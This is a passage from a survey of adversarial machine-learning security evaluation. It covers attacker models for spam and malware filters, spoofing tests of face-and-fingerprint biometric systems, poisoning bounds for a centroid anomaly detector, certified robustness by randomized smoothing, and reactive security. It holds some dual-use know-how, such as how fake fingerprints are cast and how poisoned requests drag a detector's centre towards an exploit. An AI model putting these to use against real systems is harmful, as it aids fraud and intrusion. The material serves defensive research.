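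The objection is weaker where each unit of distance is something an attacker does. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier work on spam that limited the number of changed words and gave a realistic reason for the limit. Each unit of the PDF budget is also a real action, but adding fifty keywords is hardly more trouble than adding five, so the budget does not describe a limit that malware authors face. Their actual constraint is that the file must still infect a computer.

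### Limits on the kind of change

Designers can build that sort of limit into a simulated attack by restricting which changes the attacker can make. One example is the rule that PDF keywords can only increase. Similarly, Dalvi and colleagues let one of their spammers replace words only with synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. That spammer still got about 85% as many messages past the standard filter as one who could add any words.

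Even when an attack is limited by rules about features, it still has to produce a real file or message. Keyword counts are easy to turn back into a PDF. With n-grams, which are short overlapping sequences of bytes or words, one change to a file affects several features, so the feature values that an attack calculates may not correspond to any file. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real file at every step and keeping the version whose features are closest to the calculated values.

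Designers could also base the attacker's cost function on measurements instead of assumptions. A cost function based on the phishing experiment by Yuan and colleagues would penalize typing errors, which made fake pages easier to spot, but hardly penalize a new background, however many pixels it changed. An L1 or L2 limit on pixel changes would do roughly the reverse, because both norms add up changes across the whole screen and a few wrong letters cover only a small part of it.

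Lp budgets are still common for pictures in 2026, sometimes with extra conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the norm and the size of the budget as part of what a claim of robustness means. It says that neither of the norms it discusses models human vision perfectly, but that both are useful because they make the assumed attacker mathematically explicit. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) combines two limits. The average absolute change over all the values in a picture may not exceed 4/255, and each value i has its own maximum change Eᵢ. In the toy filter, a cap of 0.5 on every word would stop the L1 attack from putting its whole change into "viagra". The attacker would have to change all five words, and the total change needed would rise from 1.5 to 2.3. Caps like these could describe a real restriction, because a designer can set Eᵢ to zero for any feature that an attacker can't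 change.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also varies a cap on top of an L1 budget. It tests undefended classifiers with budgets of 2 and 4 on CIFAR pictures, and 10 and 20 on the larger ImageNet photographs. For defended classifiers, the second budget depends on the model and goes up to 12 on CIFAR and 255 on ImageNet, so the paper does not pool those results across classifiers. These budgets are totals, whereas *Don't Waste the Noise* uses an average. On a CIFAR picture, which has 3,072 values, an average of 4/255 is a total of about 48, twelve times the larger CIFAR budget for undefended classifiers.

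## Should tests of biometric systems assume a perfect fake?

Submitting a copied fingerprint or holding a photograph up to a camera is called spoofing. A fake fingerprint is harder to simulate than a reworded spam message because it is a physical object, and the designer cannot calculate what score it will get. For several years, researchers avoided making copies for their tests by assuming that an attacker's copies would be perfect.

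### Combining a face and a fingerprint

A biometric system stores a template of each client's face or fingerprint. When someone claims to be a client, a program called a matcher compares the trait they present with the template and returns a score that is higher the more alike the two are. Multimodal systems use more than one trait and combine the scores with a fusion rule. The system accepts the person if the combined score reaches a threshold. The genuine acceptance rate is the share of clients' attempts that succeed, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that succeed. In an ordinary test, the impostors present their own finger and face.

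Some fusion rules simply add or multiply the scores. The likelihood-ratio rule compares how probable the two scores are for each kind of person:

ratio = [p(fingerprint score | genuine) × p(face score | genuine)] / [p(fingerprint score | impostor) × p(face score | impostor)].

If these probabilities are exactly right, no other rule accepts more genuine users at the same false acceptance rate. Suppose each matcher returns only low, medium or high.

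| Score | Fingerprint: genuine | Fingerprint: impostor | Ratio | Face: genuine | Face: impostor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 97.9% | 0.04 | 10% | 60% | 0.167 |
| Medium | 16% | 2% | 8 | 50% | 30% | 1.67 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 40% | 10% | 4 |

With a threshold of 20, the system accepts anyone with a high fingerprint score, because even with a low face score the ratio is 133. A medium fingerprint score is enough only with a high face score, which gives a ratio of 8 × 4 = 32. The genuine acceptance rate is 80% + 16% × 40% = 86.4%, and the false acceptance rate is 0.1% + 2% × 10% = 0.3%.

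An impostor can get past a multimodal system without faking every trait, though designers commonly believed otherwise. According to Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, that belief rested on intuition and on the fact that multimodal systems are more accurate in ordinary tests. In the toy system, an impostor who perfectly copies the client's fingerprint but uses their own face gets in 80% + 16% × 10% = 81.6% of the time. Faking the face as well would raise this only to 86.4%. Faking only the face would get them in 0.9% of the time, because the rule relies mostly on the fingerprint.

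### Genuine scores in place of fake ones

The usual way to make a fake fingerprint is to have the client press a finger into a soft material like plasticine and fill the mould with gelatin, latex or silicone. A proper test needs many clients, several materials and repeated scans. The worst-case spoofing assumption avoids this work by supposing that a fake gets the same scores as the real trait. To simulate a fake fingerprint in a system that also checks faces, the designer replaces an impostor's fingerprint score with a randomly chosen genuine one, which the designer already has from ordinary testing, and leaves the face score unchanged. The assumption also seems cautious, since the designer does not have to guess how skilled the attacker is.

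Akhtar and colleagues credit Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju with using this method in 2009 to show that faking one trait could be enough to defeat a system that combined face and fingerprint, even with the likelihood-ratio rule. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju reached a similar conclusion in 2010. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers found the same weakness that year in a system that also used the iris. They defined the spoof false acceptance rate as the share of spoofing attempts that succeed, and suggested setting the threshold where this rate equals the share of genuine users rejected. That makes spoofing harder but rejects more genuine users.

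The researchers who compared eight spam filters in 2014 also assumed a perfect fake in one example of their framework for simulating attacks. They took scores for 517 people from a collection published by NIST, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person for each matcher. They trained a likelihood-ratio rule on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the false acceptance rate was 0.001. It rose to about 0.10 when impostors had a perfect copy of the client's face, and to about 0.70 when they had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. They concluded that the system was no more secure than its individual matchers.

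The 0.70 is approximate because that test used only about 100 genuine fingerprint scores to simulate the fakes. A bigger uncertainty is whether any actual fake would score as well as a genuine fingerprint.

### What real fakes score

The 2010 experiments by Rodrigues and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt the assumption of a perfect fake, because they included some actual fake fingerprints whose scores differed significantly from genuine ones. *Robustness of multi-modal biometric verification systems under realistic spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2011) tested the earlier conclusions with realistic fakes. A larger study, *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012), confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to fool a multi-modal system, but found that assuming a perfect fake can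 be too pessimistic.

Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, tested systems with fingerprint copies made with the clients' cooperation, face photographs shown on a laptop screen, and personal photographs that some clients supplied. The table shows how often the likelihood-ratio rule accepted impostors who faked one trait, at a threshold where it accepted 1% of ordinary impostors.

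| Faked trait | Real fakes accepted | Perfect fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, latex | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| Fingerprint, silicone | 21.3% | 96.8% |
| Face, photograph similar to the template | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Face, personal photograph | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The gap for silicone widened at a stricter threshold. When the system accepted only 0.1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 10.0% of impostors using silicone fingerprints, compared with the 94.0% predicted by assuming a perfect fake.

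Fake fingerprints score lower because copying introduces flaws. A matcher compares minutiae, the small details where ridges end or divide, and a cast does not reproduce all of them. Displaying a photograph on a screen adds no flaws that lower a face matcher's score, so photographs resembling the template scored almost as well as the clients. Personal photographs, taken at other times and in other lighting, scored lower. The table alone does not show this difference between the two kinds of photograph, because the rule gave the face so little weight that even a perfect copy hardly helped.

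These results still show that an attacker doesn't have to fake every trait. When the fake fingerprint was made of latex, faking the face as well raised the success rate only from 64.9% to 66.4%. Adding a second trait did help in Akhtar's comparison, where impostors who faked both traits were less likely to fool the combined system than to fool either matcher alone.

No public collection had real fakes of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar created artificial test subjects by pairing one person's face with another's fingerprint at random. He averaged the results over 25 runs with different pairings and divisions of the data.

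### A rule hardened against the wrong fake

Designers can't treat the worst-case assumption simply as a safety margin, because it has been used to design systems as well as to test them. In 2009, Rodrigues and colleagues used it to build a more secure rule, which Akhtar calls the extended likelihood-ratio rule. The rule includes simulated spoofers among the impostors when calculating the denominator of the ratio. The designer has to guess how common spoofing is, because no training data can show it.

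Suppose the designer of the toy system expects half of all impostors to use their own traits, a quarter to have a perfect fake fingerprint, and a quarter to have a perfect fake face. A high fingerprint score with a low face score now looks suspicious, because only 8% of genuine users get that combination, while 48% of impostors with a perfect fake fingerprint do. The combination's ratio falls from 133 to 0.67. With a new threshold of 1, the rule accepts anyone who has no low score.

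The hardened rule accepts 96% × 90% = 86.4% of genuine users, the same as before. It rejects the 8% with a high fingerprint score and a low face score, and instead accepts the 8% who score medium on both. A poor fake fingerprint might score high 5% of the time, medium 45% and low 50%.

| Impostor | Plain rule accepts | Hardened rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Own finger, own face | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Perfect fake fingerprint, own face | 81.6% | 38.4% |
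| Poor fake fingerprint, own face | 9.5% | 20.0% |

The hardened rule halves the success rate of perfect fakes but doubles that of poor ones, because it had to become more lenient about medium fingerprint scores, which are the scores poor fakes get.

Experiments with actual fakes have found similar reversals. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) set each rule to reject 2% of genuine users and tested it on fakes not used to design it. The plain likelihood-ratio rule accepted 37.8% of impostors with fake fingerprints, and the extended rule accepted 49.8%. The standard deviations between runs were 22 and 28 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

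Akhtar found a different drawback, that the extended rule can reject more genuine users. In the silicone experiment, at the threshold that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the extended rule rejected 8.3% of genuine users, against 4.6% for the plain rule. The extended rule let in almost as many fake fingerprints as the plain rule, 9.6% against 10.0%. He had assumed that only 1% of impostors try spoofing. At more lenient thresholds, the two rules performed almost identically.

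An even simpler way to require a good match on both traits is to use only the lower of the two scores. In the 2016 tests, this rule accepted 53.5% of impostors with fake fingerprints, more than any other rule. It needed a low threshold to avoid rejecting too many genuine users, and that threshold also let in 3.8% of ordinary impostors, while most of the other rules let in almost none.

### Simulating better and worse fakes

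Akhtar and colleagues kept the idea of simulating scores but dropped the assumption that the fake is perfect. They introduced a number, α, which they call fake strength. If genuine and impostor scores both follow bell curves, the scores of fakes follow one with

mean = α × genuine mean + (1 − α) × impostor mean,

and the same formula for the standard deviation. Suppose genuine fingerprints average 50 with a standard deviation of 12, and impostors' fingerprints average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Fakes of strength 0.15 would then average 16 with a standard deviation of 5.2. A strength of 0 gives the ordinary test, and a strength of 1 gives the worst-case assumption. Plotting false acceptance against α therefore produces a security evaluation curve whose horizontal axis measures the quality of the fake.

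They drew such curves for systems built from the NIST scores. In one system set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, more than half of the impostors with a fake fingerprint got in once α passed 0.15. Faking the face raised false acceptance more gradually, although the rate eventually exceeded 10% in every system. The fingerprint matcher separated genuine users from impostors better, so the rule relied on it more. Akhtar and colleagues warn against comparing the two curves at the same α, because a strength of 0.15 for a face has no fixed relation to a strength of 0.15 for a fingerprint.

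The curves show that fakes can be dangerous without being nearly perfect, but they don't show how good real fakes are. In his thesis, Akhtar looked for the α that best reproduced measured scores, this time mixing individual genuine and impostor scores instead of bell curves. The best fit was 0.91 for photographs of faces on a screen and 0.05 for silicone fingerprints, though the fit was much worse for the fingerprints. Designers will rarely know α in advance, so he also proposed ranking fusion rules at every value of α and choosing one that ranks well over the plausible range.

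A single α treats every fake as equally good, which real fingerprint copies are not. Most of them score much like an impostor's own finger, while a few score almost as well as the client's. The 2016 meta-analysis therefore draws a new α for each attempt:

fake score = α × a random genuine score + (1 − α) × a random impostor score.

The value of α comes from a beta distribution over the range from 0 to 1, and the designer sets its mean and spread. Biggio and colleagues estimated both from earlier experiments with real fakes, which fell into six groups. They measured the danger of each group by the probability that α exceeds 0.5.

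| Fakes | Mean of α | Spread of α | Chance that α exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint: alginate, silicone (2009) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprint: gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12.3% |
| Fingerprint: latex, silicone (2011) | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35.7% |
| Face: personal photographs, masks | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Face: printed photographs | 0.78 | 0.19 | 89.8% |
| Face: photographs on a screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 98.8% |

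Biggio and colleagues found that these values depended mainly on how the fake was made and hardly at all on the sensor or matcher. A designer could therefore use them to test a new system without making fakes. But silicone appears in both the least and the most dangerous groups of fake fingerprints, so knowing the material is not always enough to choose the right values.

To allow for fakes that nobody has made yet, they also tried many other combinations of mean and spread, which gave a band of possible false acceptance rates instead of a single figure. They then tested the method on two newer collections, one of fake fingerprints made from materials including gelatin, Play-Doh and Ecoflex, and one of faces shown on paper or a mobile screen. The measured results almost always fell inside the bands. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the bands run from almost useless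 fakes to almost perfect ones.

The method was less successful at choosing a rule for combining the two scores. Biggio and colleagues trained a support vector machine on simulated fakes from the most dangerous fingerprint and face groups, and it beat every other rule in simulation. On the new fakes, it had the lowest false acceptance rate for fingerprints, at 17.9%, but the highest for faces, at 19.1%, compared with 3.1% for the plain likelihood-ratio rule. The new faces were far worse copies than the simulated ones, with a 14% chance that α exceeded 0.5, compared with 98.8% in simulation. When Biggio and colleagues counted ordinary impostors as half of all attempts and each kind of spoofing as a quarter, the best rule on the new fakes was to multiply the two scores. This gave a false acceptance rate of 7.1%, against 9.3% for the support vector machine, though the differences were again small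 compared with the variation between runs.

### Testing with real fakes

A simulation that starts from matching scores also can't test any defence that examines the object itself, such as a liveness detector, which looks for signs that a finger or face is fake. Chingovska (2015) proposed evaluating systems that combine a matcher with such a detector on genuine users, ordinary impostors and spoofing attacks.

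The international standard for testing defences against spoofing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, relies on actual fakes. Under its second edition, published in 2023, testers present fakes to the sensor and report errors separately for each kind of fake, so a good result on gelatin does not hide a bad one on latex. For a liveness detector, they report the share of fakes it classifies as real traits and the share of real traits it classifies as fakes. For a complete system, they also report how often it accepts an impostor with a fake as the client. A detector's error rates cannot replace this last figure, since a fake that gets past the detector may still fail to match.

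Making fakes for a test brings back the expense that assuming perfect ones avoids, and testers can only make the kinds they know about. The assumption is useful for a quick check of one finished system. If a higher score never hurts a person's chance of acceptance, a system that stops perfect fakes will also stop any that score lower. A failure is harder to interpret, as the silicone results show. The assumption is a poor basis for choosing between rules or training new ones, because the rule that does best against perfect fakes may do worse than others against the ones attackers can make.

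The worst case can also change when the designer adds a defence. In Akhtar's figures, latex was the most dangerous fingerprint material, with about 65% of impostors accepted, against 21% for silicone. Suppose a new liveness detector catches 95% of latex fakes but only half of silicone ones, regardless of how well they match. The system would then accept about 3% of impostors using latex and more than 10% of those using silicone. A designer who tested the new system only with latex, the old worst case, would miss the more dangerous attack.

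## Can the damage an attacker does be bounded by proof?

A simulated attack can show that a classifier is weak but not that it is secure, because a better attack might succeed. A proof bounds the damage from every attack that stays within stated limits, including attacks nobody has thought of.

Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, proposed a method for producing such proofs. In its fuller form, it has four steps:

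1. Specify the learning method and the attacker's goal and knowledge in mathematical terms.
2. State the attacker's constraints, such as the share of traffic they control.
3. Find the best attack that obeys the constraints.
4. Calculate an upper bound on what that attack achieves.

The researchers then test experimentally whether the bound is tight, meaning that a real attack can come close to it. The specification in the first two steps resembles the adversary model of Biggio and colleagues. The third step is harder than in a simulation because the designer must prove that no better attack exists.

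### Dragging a moving average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a detector that learns what normal web requests look like and flags unusual ones. It represents each request as a point and computes the centre (average) of the n points it has learned from. It accepts a new request if its point lies within a radius r of the centre, then updates the centre to include that point.

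An attacker whose exploit lies outside the radius first sends harmless requests that the detector accepts, each chosen to pull the centre towards the exploit. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the centre is, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute roughly the same average.

The detector only learns from points within r of the centre, so no single point can pull further than one at the very edge, in the exact direction of the exploit. Suppose the detector remembers everything. The kth attack point lies a distance r from the current centre and joins n + k − 1 earlier points, so it moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i attack points, the shift D, measured in radii, is

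D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x over the preceding unit interval, and the areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). So the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph had shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially with D.

A detector that keeps all its past data adapts more and more slowly to changes in legitimate traffic. Designers can avoid this by fixing the weight of each new point at 1/n, so that the new centre is c + (x − c)/n. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n, however long the attack has lasted, and D = i/n. The table shows how many attack points are needed when the detector starts with 1,000 points.

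| Shift in radii | All points count | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The fixed-weight rule simplifies the mathematics. A real detector might instead keep exactly 1,000 points and drop one whenever it learns a new one. Dropping a point at random gives the same shift on average. Dropping the oldest helps the attacker, because the oldest point lies behind the moving centre and removing it pushes the centre further forward, although Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent. With this rule, the same kind of calculation gives about 2,700 points as enough for a shift of five radii.

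Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the remaining points varied. In their simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and with many features it moved faster than under the fixed-weight rule.

### Capping traffic and false alarms

These figures are for an attacker who sends all the traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν, each attack point still moves the centre forward by r/n, but each normal point moves it back by D × r/n on average, because normal points lie on average at the original centre. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, and moving it five radii would take 83% of the traffic.

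This argument assumes that the detector keeps learning from all normal requests, even after the centre has moved so far that some of them fall outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov call the assumption artificial and replace it with a rule that an operator could apply. If the detector flags more than a share α of normal traffic, the operator restores a safe version and stops the learning. The bound becomes

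D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, barely higher than before. The rule might let an attacker stop the detector from learning at all by causing false alarms on purpose. The analysis does not cover attackers with that aim.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. To turn the calculated attack points into real requests, they joined pieces of recorded requests and put them in a part of the message that servers are supposed to ignore, although such long requests would be conspicuous. In one experiment, the detector learned from 250 requests and used the nearest-point rule, and the attacker controlled all the traffic. Every exploit got in after the attacker had sent fewer than 90 requests, at most 35% of the number the detector had started with.

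Another experiment, with 1,000 training requests, shows why so few were needed. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At such distances, remembering every point hardly slows the attacker down, as the first row of the table shows. The exponential guarantee is correct but offers almost no protection against these exploits.

The cap on the attacker's share of traffic matters more. Inverting the simpler bound shows that the attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. This minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 exploits. The 15.2% figure was for an exploit against Microsoft's web server. With a false alarm cap of 0.5%, the simulated attack using that exploit failed at 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the bound was tight in this case. Reaching 15% of the traffic would be difficult on a busy site, but a single computer could do it on a quiet one.

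### When the attacker chooses how often to attack

An evaluation can also go wrong because the attacker changes the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but flags 1% of normal events, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, imagined an attacker who can change three things within stated limits: the base rate of attacks, the share of attacks that newly evade the detector, and the share of normal events that newly raise false alarms. The designer calculates each threshold's expected cost under the worst combination of these changes and picks the threshold with the lowest. This guarantees that the expected cost in use will not exceed the calculated figure, provided the attacker stays within the limits.

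They tried this on computer logs from a 1998 collection, with a simple detector that flagged any program started with an unusually long input. A missed attack cost 850 and a false alarm 100. They chose the threshold on two weeks of logs, which contained 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks, then applied it to three other weeks. The worst case assumed that 10% of attacks would newly escape and that one normal run in 10,000 would newly raise an alarm. The table gives the cost per program run, with the worst case calculated from their figures for both thresholds.

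| Threshold | Test weeks | Worst case | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | 0.0283 | 0.0520 | 0.0693 |
| 773 | 0.0314 | 0.0519 | 0.0273 |

399 is better by the ordinary test, since it caught all 13 attacks, but the worst-case method ranks 773 higher. 773 missed three attacks but raised no false alarms, and it did far better in use. Its lead under the worst-case method was very small, though, and 399 would have come out ahead if Cárdenas and colleagues had assumed that 9% of attacks would escape instead of 10%. 399 also did much worse in use than its supposed worst case, so the changes between the two periods must have gone beyond the assumed limits. Cárdenas and colleagues admit that such limits are hard to estimate.

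A bound is more reliable when it doesn't depend on a guess of this kind. In Cárdenas and Baras (2006), *Evaluation of Classifiers*, the attacker may choose any base rate, meaning the fraction of events that are attacks. A detector catches 75% of attacks and flags 50% of normal events, and an operator decides whether to investigate. An operator who always follows the alarms is wrong half the time if nobody attacks. One who follows them with probability 4/5 and otherwise ignores them is wrong 4/5 × 0.5 = 40% of the time if nobody attacks. If every event is an attack, that operator is wrong 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.25 = 40% of the time. The error rate is also 40% for every base rate in between, so the attacker gains nothing by changing it. This guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the detector's two error rates.

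Cárdenas and Baras also distinguish attackers by their goal. Some want to make the designer's own measure of performance as bad as possible. Others, like the spammer in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, have goals of their own. Modelling the second kind is more realistic, but a classifier may do worse than predicted if the real attacker wants something else. A bound against the first kind holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as they have no more power than the model allows, but it may be too pessimistic.

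### Certified accuracy

The best attack on an average is easy to find, but finding the best attack on a deep network usually isn't feasible. By 2019, methods that could determine exactly whether any small change would fool a network had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes internally). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this limit by building a new classifier on top of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the technique, but with a looser bound.

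The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the network's most common answer. Let p be the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every change whose L2 size is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

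where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64.

The proof is based on the network that would be easiest to fool. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the networks that give the original answer on a share p of the first cloud, the one that gives it least often on the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with every point beyond it in the other class. Even that network still gives the original answer on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ) of the moved cloud, which is more than half as long as |δ| is less than R. The only information the proof needs about the network is p.

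For a classifier that adds up weights, the formula gives the exact distance to the threshold. In the toy filter, if word features can take any value, the message "viagra, free, click" lies 1.0 from the threshold in straight-line distance. With σ = 1, the filter blocks 84% of the noisy copies, so the formula also gives Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 1.0.

The certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test items that the classifier gets right with an R of at least r. Plotted against r, it is a counterpart to the security evaluation curve. The certified curve lies on or below the true one and a simulated curve lies on or above it, so a designer who has both knows the range in which the true curve lies. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

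| L2 radius | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Sampling also limits R to about 3.8σ, because p might be slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. Classifying a picture without certifying a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause such close votes on purpose, and the certificate does not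 prevent this.

### Realistic limits or provable ones?

The ImageNet radii are smaller than they look. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a change of L2 size 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which is common in simulated tests, a change can have an L2 size of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. We can therefore learn very little from the certificates about how the classifier would do in such a test. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have used other kinds of noise to certify other shapes of region and, in separate work, have proved limits on what smoothing can do.

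Gilmer and colleagues' objections to small-change budgets apply equally to a certificate. The proof does not cover someone who crops a picture, or an intruder who disguises an exploit as a normal request instead of poisoning the detector. A better simulation can at least include these attackers without anyone having to solve for the best attack.

A bound is most useful when the operator can enforce its assumptions. An operator can enforce Kloft and Laskov's cap on the false alarm rate α by measuring the rate on traffic known to be normal and stopping the learning when it rises. The share ν of poisoned requests is harder to limit, because an attacker can send requests from many addresses and the operator cannot tell which ones are poisoned. No operator can force a person who uploads a picture to keep their changes within an L2 radius.

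Proofs also tend to cover either a very simple classifier or one changed to make the proof possible. Kloft and Laskov's bound is almost exact because their detector is just an average and a radius. Smoothing works with networks of any size, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower and less accurate. The guaranteed radius is the largest provable from p alone, and a particular network may be safe well beyond it. Regret bounds drop most assumptions about the attack, but they limit only how much worse a defender does than the best fixed choice.

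## Can a defender who only reacts do as well as one who plans ahead?

Regret is how much worse a learner does over time than the best fixed choice would have done against the same events. If a team that changes its spam filter every week lets 900 spam messages through in a year, and the best single filter would have let through 850 from the same mail, the team's regret is 50. Some learning methods keep regret low whatever happens, which makes them attractive to defenders who cannot predict attacks.

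Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, used this property to prove that a defender who learns only from past attacks can, under certain conditions, do almost as well as one who knew the whole system from the start. Their result challenges the common view that proactive defence is always better. Their defender is a company's security chief, who divides a budget among the parts of a computer network. The designers of a spam filter make a similar choice when they divide their time among defences against misspellings, images and added words.

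### The attack graph

Barth and colleagues describe the system as a graph. Each vertex is a state that an attacker can bring about, such as control of the web server, and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a start vertex, and the attacker collects the reward at every vertex along it.

The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Spending d(e) on edge e makes it more expensive to use, and the attacker pays

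cost = Σ d(e)/w(e)

over the edges on the path. The attack surface w(e) measures how hard the edge is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it to the width of a hallway that the defender is walling off with bricks: the wider the hallway, the more bricks it takes to build the wall to a given height.

The attacker's profit is the total reward minus the total cost. The return on attack is the total reward divided by the total cost, so the defender doesn't have to measure the attacker's costs and the defense budget in the same units. Barth and colleagues assume that attackers will go elsewhere if the return is low enough.

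In one example from Barth and colleagues, an intruder can reach a company's web server from the internet and its customer database from the web server. The web server has a reward of 1 and an attack surface of 1. The database has a reward of 9 and an attack surface of only 1/9, because it accepts a much narrower range of requests. The figures in the example imply a budget of 2.

| Spent on web server | Spent on database | Return from attacking the web server only | Return from going on to the database |
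|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | unlimited | 0.56 |

An equal split is the best plan, because any other split raises one of the returns above 1. If only one vertex had a reward, the best plan would be to spend everything on the set of edges that cuts that vertex off from the start and has the smallest total surface. Companies do something similar when they put a firewall between their network and the internet.

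The game lasts T rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The defender divides the budget among the edges.
2. The attacker, who can see how the defender has divided it, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which edges the attacker used and how large their surfaces are.
4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the rewards.

Attackers in the game need not be rational. The reactive defender never learns the rewards and knows nothing about an edge until an attacker uses it. The proactive defender knows the whole graph, including the rewards, but must choose one division of the budget and keep it for the entire game.

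### Moving the budget towards attacked edges

In the first round, the reactive defender knows of no edges and spends nothing. After that, every edge that attackers have used gets a weight,

weight(e) = (1/β)^(n(e)/w(e)),

where n(e) is the number of attacks so far that used the edge and β is a parameter between 0 and 1. Each edge's share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

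Suppose attackers have used one edge three times and another once, both edges have a surface of 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 2³ = 8 and 2¹ = 2, so the edges get 80% and 20% of the budget. If the edge with three attacks had a surface of 3, its weight would be 2 and each edge would get half. The algorithm favours edges where a unit of budget raises the attacker's cost most.

A small β moves money quickly and a β close to 1 moves it slowly. Barth and colleagues let β rise with the number of attacks:

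β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln N / (s + 1))),

where N is the number of edges revealed so far and s is the number of attacks. After the four attacks in the example, β is 0.66 and the shares are 70% and 30%. If the same pattern continued for 100 attacks, 75 on one edge and 25 on the other, the edge with 75 would get 99.6% of the budget. This is right if the pattern holds, because money spent on that edge raises the cost of three times as many attacks. An attacker who watches the budget would switch to the neglected edge, and the algorithm would then start moving money back.

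### What the two theorems guarantee

Barth and colleagues' theorem about profit compares the reactive defender with every possible fixed plan, for any graph and any series of attacks. The attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against the plan by at most

B √(ln N / 2T) + B (ln N + m)/T,

where N is now the total number of edges and m is the average of 1/w(e). The proof requires every surface to be at least 1. The database in the example has a surface of 1/9, but multiplying every surface and the budget by nine leaves all the costs unchanged and meets the condition. The leading term of the bound then becomes nine times as large.

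With a budget of 100, ten edges of surface 1 and 100 rounds, the bound is about 14 per round (10.7 + 3.3). It falls to 3.7 after 1,000 rounds and 1.1 after 10,000.

Whether 14 is small depends on the attacks. Suppose all ten edges lead directly from the start to a target. If attackers use the same edge every time, the best plan spends the whole budget on that edge and makes each attack cost 100, so the reactive defender makes attacks cost at least 86 on average. If attackers use all ten edges equally often, any plan that spends the whole budget makes an attack cost 10 on average. The theorem therefore guarantees only that attacks against the reactive defender cost at least 10 − 14 = −4 on average. Since a cost can't be negative, a hundred rounds are too few for the theorem to be useful in this case.

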